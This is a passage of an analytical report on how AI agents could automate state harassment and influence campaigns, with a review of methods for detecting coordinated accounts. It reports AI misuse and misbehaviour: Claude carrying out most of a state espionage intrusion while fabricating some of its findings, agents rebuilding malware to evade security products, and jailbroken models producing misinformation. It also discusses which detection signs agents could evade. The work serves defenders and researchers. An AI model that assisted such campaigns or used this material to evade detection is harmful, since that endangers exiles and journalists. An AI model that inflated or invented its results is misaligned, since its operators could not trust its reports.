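When offline work takes 40 per cent of the hours, 120 of the remaining 175 people do it. Better models cannot reduce that number. Slow checking takes even more labour in this example, but a unit can choose to check less, and probably will if it does not mind mistakes.

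The estimate of 2.4 times as much work holds only if people can move freely between tasks. The offline staff would have to grow from 45 to about 110, so dozens of commenters would have to become officers who knock on doors. If nobody changed jobs, the 255 desk staff could do about 3.3 times as much desk work, but the number of visits to relatives would stay the same.

The saving in wages can also differ from the saving in hours. Writers with good English earned about twice as much as other commenters at the Internet Research Agency. If writing and translation cost twice as much per hour as the other tasks, 37 per cent of the wage bill would remain instead of 41 per cent. But the formula leaves out the people who build and repair the agents. Ten engineers would raise the number of remaining staff from 123 to 133, and might earn more than the staff they replaced.

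### AI swarms

The argument for a larger saving is that agents would work in ways that people cannot. Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to responses, work on several platforms and need very little human oversight. They argue that a single adversary could operate thousands of such personas.

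Schroeder and colleagues see three limits on operations run by people: cost, how fast they can post and how fast they can improve their messages. The earlier cases illustrate the last two. A commenter in St Petersburg needed about five minutes for each comment, and the operators who attacked Takaichi took until the following month to post a more idiomatic version of their Japanese hashtag. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to post around the clock, run millions of small experiments and keep the versions that work.

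They also write that a swarm could aim tailored abuse at a dissident or journalist from thousands of personas that adjust to the target's replies, while making the abuse look spontaneous. The target might withdraw from public life before monitoring teams could tell the swarm from genuine critics. Maria Ressa, who co-wrote the article, has been the target of a hate campaign herself.

However, Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm includes operating with little oversight, so their article explains what a government could do with one and does not measure how much labour it would save. They call their accounts of harm conditional. The Iranian agents are the nearest state-backed example, and officials described that campaign as crude.

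Agents may also gain less from testing and revising messages in harassment than in propaganda. A campaign aimed at a million voters can use likes and shares to compare messages, but an exile who never answers gives the agents almost nothing to learn from. Engagement figures do not show her fear, and if she stops publishing, the agents cannot tell which message caused it.

### A comparison from hacking

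The best evidence of agents doing most of the work in a state-sponsored operation comes from espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators gave their software a target, and it divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. People approved the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take.

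Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. In one sequence that ended in a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In a database theft, the figures were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. Claude also wrote the records that let one operator take over from another, which suggests that agents could do much of the internal reporting.

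If people kept 15 per cent of all the desk work in the worked example, the unit would need about 83 of its 300 staff. If offline work also took up 40 per cent of hours, it would need 147.

One reason not to apply the hacking figure directly to harassment campaigns is that the share of work AI does is not the same as the share of labour it saves. At its peak, the group's system made several requests a second, more activity than any team of people would have attempted. Suppose a team used to spend 100 hours on an operation, and still does, while agents add work that would have taken people another 900 hours. AI then does 90 per cent of the work but saves no labour.

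Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Trying a password quickly shows whether it works, but checking whether a dossier names the right relative takes longer.

Harassment is also more tolerant of factual errors, because a false accusation can serve a smear as well as a true one. The unit need not check every insult, but it does need to check that the agent has the right person and has not revealed who runs it. In practice, a unit might examine dossiers closely and let abusive replies through unread, which would give research a much higher *r* than posting.

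Later cases make the espionage campaign look less exceptional. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that the same way of working had spread to every class of hacker it investigated, though people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than forty companies in about 34 hours.

A Russian espionage group used agents to watch for signs that security products had recognised its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer recognised it. A harassment unit might use agents to notice when a platform bans an account and to prepare a replacement. This would raise the automation rate for account upkeep, the unit's most labour-intensive desk task. But rebuilding a program takes only computing time, whereas a new social media account also has to be verified and aged.

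### Reasons to expect a smaller saving

Agents save little money where labour is already cheap. With Musser's range of wages and the same assumptions about checking and usable drafts as before, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $300,000 if a handwritten post costs six cents, and about $14 million if it costs $1.91. Where ordinary officials write comments as an unpaid part of their jobs, as in Zhanggong, there may be no wages to cut.

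But cheap staff often don't speak foreign languages, so the objection is strongest for domestic commenting and weaker for campaigns against exiles, who live among speakers of other languages.

Offline work limits the saving however capable the model is, but the effect varies by campaign. The Saudi commenters spent nearly all their time online, so their work resembles the row with no offline work, where 31 per cent of the labour remains. Police who question relatives and put up posters are closer to the row with 40 per cent. A government can also reduce its offline share by dropping the visits. That would make its campaigns cheaper but less frightening, because exiles cannot block police visits to their relatives the way they can block an account.

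The number of useful accounts and the size of their audience limit what extra output can achieve. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion. The paper opens with Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. That saved office work, even if no foreign reader was persuaded.

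DiResta's doubt matters for labour because a government that cares about results gains little from saving hours on useless work. Most of the tweets from the Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter exposed in 2022 received no likes. A few did spread, and the most successful drew 31,303 engagements, but DiResta and colleagues found that the networks had largely failed to achieve meaningful reach. Agents could have written those tweets for almost nothing, but most would still have had no audience.

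One reply is that persuasion was never the only aim. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Jackson interviews Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who tracked false stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. Warren and Linvill research operations that try to change what people talk about, not what they believe. A smear against an exile could work the same way if it led her neighbours or employer to search for her name. But a story about an exiled journalist usually lacks the large ready-made audience that a story about a wartime president has.

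The other reply is that harassment can succeed even if only the target reads it. DiResta's doubt about public opinion is therefore a good reason to expect little from automated propaganda, but it applies less to automated threats. The shortage of good accounts also matters less for harassment, since a new account is enough to send a threat.

Bureaucratic incentives are a further reason to doubt that staff numbers would fall. The Internet Research Agency fined writers who missed their quotas, and the 912 unit tracked each officer's performance. Such offices reward visible activity. A manager whose budget and rank depend on a team of 300 has little reason to tell superiors that 123 could do the work. OpenAI's accounts of the two operations it exposed in October 2026, one Russian and one Iranian, each include a section on internal reporting. If superiors cannot tell whether activity has any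 effect, agents may just produce more of it to report.

This is an inference from how the offices worked, since no published document shows a manager hiding savings made with AI. It also applies poorly to contractors, because a company with a fixed-price contract keeps whatever it saves on wages and so has an incentive to employ fewer people.

### Whether savings would go into more targets

If a unit keeps its staff, lower labour per campaign could mean more campaigns. In 2023 OpenAI warned that language models could make influence operations cheap enough for new actors to run, and that propagandists for hire might gain an advantage. A government that had no harassment unit before would save no labour by using agents, and its first campaign would add to the total number of campaigns.

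In the worked example, each campaign needs 41 per cent of its former labour, so an existing unit's total labour falls only if its number of campaigns stays below 2.4 times the former level. Above that, the unit needs more people than it had before it adopted agents.

Campaigns without offline work would take even less labour. Suppose a full campaign used to take 100 hours and now takes 41, of which 15 are offline. An online-only campaign would then take 26 hours, so the 59 hours saved on each existing target would be enough for more than two online-only campaigns. With the same staff, a unit could continue to pressure the families of its existing targets and add more than two new targets for each existing one, who would face only online abuse.

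The calculation estimates how much a unit could do, which may be more than its superiors want. In the 912 case, headquarters issued the standing order to harass Guo Wengui. If someone senior has to approve every target, saving hours does not by itself add targets. The unit might instead watch the same critics more closely, reply to everything they post or continue the abuse at night, which could make them suffer more.

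The list of targets seems more likely to grow where junior officers or contractors choose them, because dossiers that can be compiled quickly make it practical to pursue obscure people as well as prominent ones.

Evidence about influence operations is mixed. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika study (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), reports that the campaigns it examined had become faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected generative AI to make operations more sophisticated. Faster, larger campaigns are what one would expect if operators used the labour they saved to increase their output.

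*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the contractor Two Six Technologies of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that the accounts behaved more like people, used more visual content and posted translated material for new audiences, rather than flooding the platform. The company identified the accounts with its own machine-learning models, so the finding depends on how well those models detect covert accounts. They might entirely miss an operation that had become very good at imitating people.

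The two findings can both be true, because operators may spend the hours they save on more posts for one audience and on better accounts for another. Neither study counted the people under attack. The most useful evidence for that count would be a unit's target lists from before and after it began to use agents, like the daily lists of people to threaten that directors sent to the Saudi commenters.

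## Which signs of coordination would remain

Replacing operators with agents would leave fewer staff who could leak documents, so investigators would depend more on the accounts themselves. In the 2023 case, the FBI had internal police records that tied accounts to named officers. Outside researchers rarely get such records, so they look for accounts that resemble one another more than accounts run by independent people should.

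### What investigators look for

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) set out the approach that many later methods follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, such as sharing links, and connect accounts that shared the same links. They then treat unusually tightly connected groups as possibly coordinated.

The table lists the main signs. The last column is a judgement based on published research, since nobody has compared the same campaign run by people and by agents.

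| Sign | Example | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Identical message templates sent to two Uyghur activists | Likely to weaken |
| Language errors | The unidiomatic Japanese hashtag against Sanae Takaichi | Likely to weaken |
| Office hours | Abuse of Uyghur activists that usually stopped at weekends | Likely to weaken, unless people approve the posts |
| Synchronised timing | Near-identical articles on several sites within three minutes | May weaken |
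| Shared links and hashtags | #SudanIslamists, posted with near-identical graphics | Likely to persist where a campaign wants an audience |
| Common target | Four fake accounts insulting Guo Wengui in one conversation | Likely to persist |
| Bursts of account creation | Five Bluesky accounts impersonating Hui Bo, all from one day | Likely to persist |
| Shared infrastructure | About 70 false news sites behind one hosting set-up | Likely to persist |
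| Unusually steady personas | None on real platforms so far | May appear |
| Machine-like activity | MJ Rathbun's regular activity, day and night, for 59 hours | May appear |

### A detection method, step by step

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, tested a method on nine operations linked to six states. Their data contained about 19 million posts from 152,000 accounts. A platform had attributed roughly 10,000 of the accounts to the operations, and the rest belonged to users who had posted on related topics at around the same time. The method has six steps:

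1. Collect three kinds of shared item: retweeted posts, hashtags and links. Drop accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts and items that fewer than ten accounts used, then drop accounts that have fewer than ten different items left.
2. Build a network that connects each account to its items and records how often it used each one.
3. Measure how alike each pair of accounts is, from 0 to 1, giving rare items more weight. The weight is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that ten of them shared has a weight of 4.6, and a link that 500 shared has a weight of 1.1.
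4. Estimate how alike the two accounts would be by chance. The researchers assign items at random 100,000 times, roughly preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. The share of random results at least as high as the real one gives a *p*-value, which is small when chance rarely produces such a resemblance.
5. Combine the pair's *p*-values for retweets, hashtags and links into one number.
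6. Combine each account's numbers across all the accounts it resembles, and rank the accounts from most to least suspicious.

Without the fourth step, a fixed similarity threshold would flag many enthusiasts, because accounts that post constantly about the same subject end up using the same popular hashtags. In the Cuban data, two pairs of accounts had about the same hashtag similarity, 0.74. Chance produced that much similarity less than one time in a hundred for the less active pair, but more than nine times in ten for the busier pair.

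Silva and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best version averaged about 0.75. It scored 1.0 on the Venezuelan operation but 0.34 on one of the four Iranian ones, where it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the operation's accounts.

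Those scores cover only accounts that passed the filters in the first step, and only about half of the operation accounts did. In the Chinese data, 124 of 699 remained. The filters make the statistics more reliable, but they remove accounts that post a few insults and disappear.

### Why a tight cluster is weak evidence

The method also doesn't account for topics and communities, so people with the same interests can look coordinated. Exiles who share the same petition and hashtag within an hour of a friend's arrest are coordinated, but openly and for their own reasons. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation.

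*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested whether accounts in 26 known operations acted on the same items suspiciously close together in time. The algorithms found a significantly dense group in nearly every network, whether or not that group was the operation. When the researchers pooled seven kinds of activity, such as replying, reposting and sharing links, typically only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts in the group belonged to the operation, depending on how they modelled chance. Looking at one kind of activity at a time worked better, especially reposts of the same post, but the algorithm was told how many accounts to look for.

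Older results look stronger but may not carry over to new campaigns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) combined five behaviours in 49 million tweets from operations in six countries and the users around them, reaching an AUC of 0.84. More than 95 per cent of the accounts flagged by a classifier trained on known operations were correctly identified. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests of bot detectors often overstate performance because they sample ordinary users at random, and that detectors often fail as fake personas change. It recommends testing detectors on later events and other platforms.

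Researchers can reduce false accusations by setting a strict threshold, but they then miss more operators. In *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024), a study of online discussion before the US election, strict filtering reduced a network of about 2,000 linked accounts to 34 that the researchers considered highly coordinated.

When fake accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more real people than fakes. Suppose 5,000 accounts reply to an exile in a month and 50 of them belong to a campaign. A detector that finds 80 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts would flag 40 fakes and about 50 real people. If a platform suspended all 90, some of the real people it silenced might be the exile's supporters.

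### Signs that agents weaken

Repeated text is the sign of coordination most obviously lost, because a language model can phrase the same accusation differently for every account. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detection methods, says language models make it easy to avoid signals such as many accounts pushing the same content at once. It also cites an earlier simulation in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a botnet run by language models.

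Losing text similarity as a clue may matter less to researchers than it seems, because it was already their weakest. In tests by Luceri and colleagues on operations from 2020 and earlier, it scored between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as chance. Agents also do not necessarily vary their wording. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the operators' posts resembled one another far more than ordinary users' posts did.

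Language errors should become rarer too, since models write fluently in languages that operators do not know. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) treats these errors as one of several weak flags, alongside repetitive content, recent account creation and unusual posting software. Its statistical model estimates which flags matter for each group, so investigators can still use the others if one disappears.

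Software can easily ignore or imitate office hours. Two Six Technologies studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and found that by 2026, more of the pro-Russian accounts were inactive for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would be. Accounts on both sides also posted more slowly, and their post volumes fell by half between 2024 and 2026. But if staff must approve posts, publication may still follow their working hours, even when agents do the writing.

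The company's models averaged 86 per cent precision (the share of flagged accounts that were relevant) and 83 per cent recall (the share of relevant accounts they found). The company did not attribute the accounts to either government. It excluded "burner" accounts made to push a single story, and accounts that pose as locals and never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. Harassment units use burners, so the study cannot show whether their behaviour is changing in the same way.

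### Signs that are harder to avoid

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a paper from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, recommends that defenders put detecting coordination ahead of moderating content. The false news network run by the French agency LKM Company, which Anthropic calls GTG-54002, supports that advice. The agency had Claude rewrite the same stories for different audiences, so its sites looked like unrelated local newsrooms.

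Three other signs connected the sites:

- On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.
- The agency had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all of them behind a single deployment, meaning one installation on a hosting service. An identifier for that deployment tied about 70 sites to one operator.
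- More than 250 accounts on X commented on the sites' stories. Most dated from June and July 2025, the same period as the sites, and many had AI-generated profile photographs.

Of the three signs, the three-minute match would probably disappear first, because it depends only on a publishing schedule. Shared hosting and accounts would probably last longer, because they take money and effort to set up, so operators tend to reuse them and to buy or create them in batches. Anthropic could also see the agency's prompts, so an outsider who had only the websites might not have found the network as quickly. The agency sold influence, and Anthropic reported no harassment by the agency's accounts.

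Bursts of account creation should persist as long as platforms remove accounts and operators have to replace them. Operators can avoid these bursts by repurposing old accounts for new campaigns, as Two Six Technologies found them doing. This hides the creation date but can leave a mismatch between an account's persona and its posts. One account from 2024 that presented itself as American shared a video smearing the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, during Armenia's elections.

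A common target is the sign of coordination that is hardest for a harassment campaign to remove, because its accounts have to reach the same person. This sign is imperfect because genuine critics also reach that person, as in Guo Wengui's case.

Combining signs can partly make up for this weakness. Iannucci and colleagues show mathematically that if a group coordinates in *M* independent and equally strong ways, the signal needed in each falls in proportion to 1/√*M*, so with four kinds of evidence, each could be half as strong. The real operations gained less, partly because different members used different kinds of activity.

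### Signs that agents might add

Agents could also leave traces that people do not, such as an unusually steady style and set of opinions. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether small models running on ordinary computers can keep up a political persona across many discussions. It used three open-weight models and the model built into Google's Chrome browser. Each model replied as each of eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter, to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum. It replied once to the original post and once to a person who had argued against that post. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

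Another language model, acting as judge, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its style, tone and political stance matched the persona. The median was between 4.1 and 4.3. A separate score for ideology varied across topics by about 6 per cent of its average for a typical persona, but by 23 per cent for one far-right persona. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. When the far-left and far-right personas answered a counter-argument, the judge classed between 69 and 85 per cent of their replies as extreme, up from between 42 and 64 per cent, depending on the model.

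Olejnik proposes that "excessive consistency" could help investigators recognise automated accounts. The experiment did not test this, because it included no human commenters for comparison. People who argue for one cause every day are also consistent, so investigators might mistake an exile who has campaigned against one government for ten years for an automated account. One of the four models tested also served as the judge, so it scored some of its own replies. Each reply was short and separate, so the study provides little evidence about whether a persona would stay consistent through weeks of conversation.

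Olejnik also suggests that investigators question suspected accounts, for example to check whether a persona gives the same biography from one thread to the next. Investigators can do this safely, but an exile who tries it has to keep talking to her harasser.

The files that guide agents may be better evidence of coordination than the agents' posts. Anthropic found that operators reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Two accounts that never interact in public might run on the same instructions, but only someone who can see the prompts would know.

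### What AI companies can see

Platforms and AI companies see different parts of a campaign. A platform can see network addresses, login patterns, devices and connections among accounts, as DiResta explains, though these do not always show who runs a network or whether a government directs it. Anthropic notes that it may come across an operation while people are still choosing targets and writing material, but that it cannot see what happens once the operation goes live.

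Operators who are careful elsewhere can still reveal who they are when they plan with an AI model. The Iranian propaganda officials who disguised their location to register for Claude repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with it. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, the operators behind the posts about American data centres prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and often asked for English, which is all a reader on X would have seen.

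Evidence from a social network and an AI company is stronger when combined. In Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, the illustrations in X's sample posts are the ones OpenAI had published in June. The match linked fake accounts on X to prompts on OpenAI's service.

An operator who runs an open-weight model locally sends the AI company no prompts, so the company cannot see how the model is being used. The operator can also remove the model's safeguards. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia tested eight models with prompts designed to get around their safety rules. A version of an open model without its safety training produced misinformation for 80 per cent of the relevant prompts, compared with 5.75 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

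A campaign that uses open-weight models can still be detected. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described all used such models, and officials, researchers or the platforms still found them. None of these investigators has publicly explained which signs led them to the agents, so it is hard to know whether those signs would expose a better-run campaign. Without access to the prompts, investigators have to get their evidence from platforms, infrastructure, informants or targets.

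### Researchers' access to platform data

Independent researchers used to check the platforms' claims. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of covert operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. After removing a network, Twitter would release its posts to researchers, who could judge what the accounts had done and whether anyone had noticed.

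That arrangement broke down after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and US politicians began to describe the cooperation as censorship. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the system through which companies shared information about such networks. The Observatory, which later closed under political pressure, found 81 accounts that Meta had linked to China still active on X. When X announced in 2026 that it had found a large network of suspected Chinese accounts, it described what was posted by only about one in a thousand of them. DiResta is defending a former employer, but the gap in X's disclosure is clear from its own announcement.

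The lack of data also limits detection research. Silva and colleagues write that platforms' lack of transparency makes it extremely difficult to get data on past and current operations. The operations that Luceri and colleagues studied had ended by 2020, so a method that does well on them has been shown to work only against people and simple bots. Testing it against agents would require recent takedown data, which platforms now seldom release.

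### AI-written text on real people's accounts

Some campaigns use no fake accounts. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many real people post messages that a central organiser generates for them with AI. The organiser sends an instruction through an app. A model writes a different post for each participant, imitating that person's usual style, and the participant approves and publishes it. The app records how readers react, and the organiser uses these reactions to adjust the next instruction.

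Parts of this system are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform that generates individual comments for supporters to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. For some other products they rely on marketing material, which doesn't show how well the products work.

Such a campaign leaves few of the usual signs of coordination. The accounts are old, their owners use their own phones and home connections, and the wording varies and sounds like the person posting it. The posts would still share a target and arrive in a burst after each instruction, but a genuine protest produces both patterns. Platform rules may not cover the activity either. Meta's original definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour concerned groups that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing, and Kunst and colleagues cite research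 showing that the company has since narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors".

None of the examples in the paper is a state harassment campaign, but the method would suit governments that already have willing supporters. A pro-government youth group like Ireli in Azerbaijan could provide accounts for posting insults written by AI. The state would still have to recruit and motivate people, which Kunst and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck. Recruitment also brings back the risk of leaks, which agents reduce. If an instruction reaches 5,000 phones, any of 5,000 people could leak it. The companies that sell the apps also leave financial records and depend on app stores.

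A ban on the technique could hurt dissidents. Kunst and colleagues point out that people under an authoritarian government might use the same tools to criticise it all at once, so that the police could not easily single anyone out. They therefore focus on the organisers, and want commercial coordination platforms to register, as political action committees do in the United States. They also want laws that give researchers access to platform data.

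### What is different about harassment

Most detection research concerns influence operations, which need to post a lot to reach an audience. A harassment campaign can work with far fewer posts. The method of Silva and colleagues first filters out accounts with fewer than ten posts, so it would miss an account created to insult an exile once.

Small groups are also harder to detect for a mathematical reason. Under the simplifying assumptions of Iannucci and colleagues, a practical test can find a group of *k* coordinated accounts among *n* when:

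*μ* > √*n* / (*k* − 1)

Here *μ* measures how far the resemblance between the group's members exceeds chance. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs a *μ* of about 1 to be detected, and a group of ten needs about 11. At those levels, chance would produce a resemblance as strong as a typical pair's about one time in eight for the larger group and about six times in a million for the smaller one. Searching every possible group could detect weaker signals, but it would take too much computing.

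Private messages are a further obstacle, because researchers who collect public posts would not see the images sent to Noushin's son. The platform might, but if a campaign moves between email, telephone calls and several social networks, each company sees only part of it.

The target often sees all of the abuse. She knows which accounts wrote to her, on which services and on what dates, and she may have screenshots of messages that the platform later removed. Several targets can also compare notes, as the women in the Citizen Lab study effectively did when they described shifts, weekends and identical templates to the researchers. OpenAI connected the campaign against Takaichi to the harassment of exiles partly because the same account had earlier insulted Li Ying. A record of abuse kept by one exile can therefore help identify an operation against someone else.

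Agents would be most likely to weaken the signs of coordination that targets have noticed themselves, such as copied text, clumsy translation and a drop in activity at weekends. Shared devices and network addresses are more durable signs, but only platforms can see them. A target would still know that she was under attack, but she would have more trouble showing that the attackers were connected unless the platform agreed to compare her records with its own.

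Targets can also be wrong about who is behind an attack, because someone who has received hundreds of threats has reason to suspect the next stranger who disagrees with her. To collect evidence, they have to reread the abuse, which is a lot to ask of someone who already cannot sleep because of it.

### Known cases are the ones somebody caught

All the accuracy figures above come from operations that a platform or company had already detected. Iannucci and colleagues found a sign that this distorts the results. Their crudest models of chance, which treated nearly any close timing as suspicious, recovered the known operations best. These models should have failed against a campaign that imitated ordinary people's daily rhythms, so the known operators evidently did not do this. One explanation is that operations that hid better never entered the data. Another is that the comparison accounts,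 which have at most 100 posts each in the data, made the operators stand out more than they would in reality.

The cases from AI companies have a similar bias. They involve people who used a service that could monitor them, and several of those people told it where they worked. A more discreet operator using a local model would not appear in these cases. Detection rates measured on the known cases are therefore probably too high for the unknown ones, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how many campaigns went undetected.

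Targets of harassment usually know that someone is attacking them even if no company has noticed, which offers a partial way around this problem. The Citizen Lab study did not rely on a platform's detection system to find the women in its sample, though that sample had gaps of its own. Researchers could ask exiles for lists of the accounts that abused them, and platforms could check how many of those accounts they had already linked to an operation. The remaining accounts would include some genuine critics, but the comparison would give a first estimate of how much harassment goes undetected.
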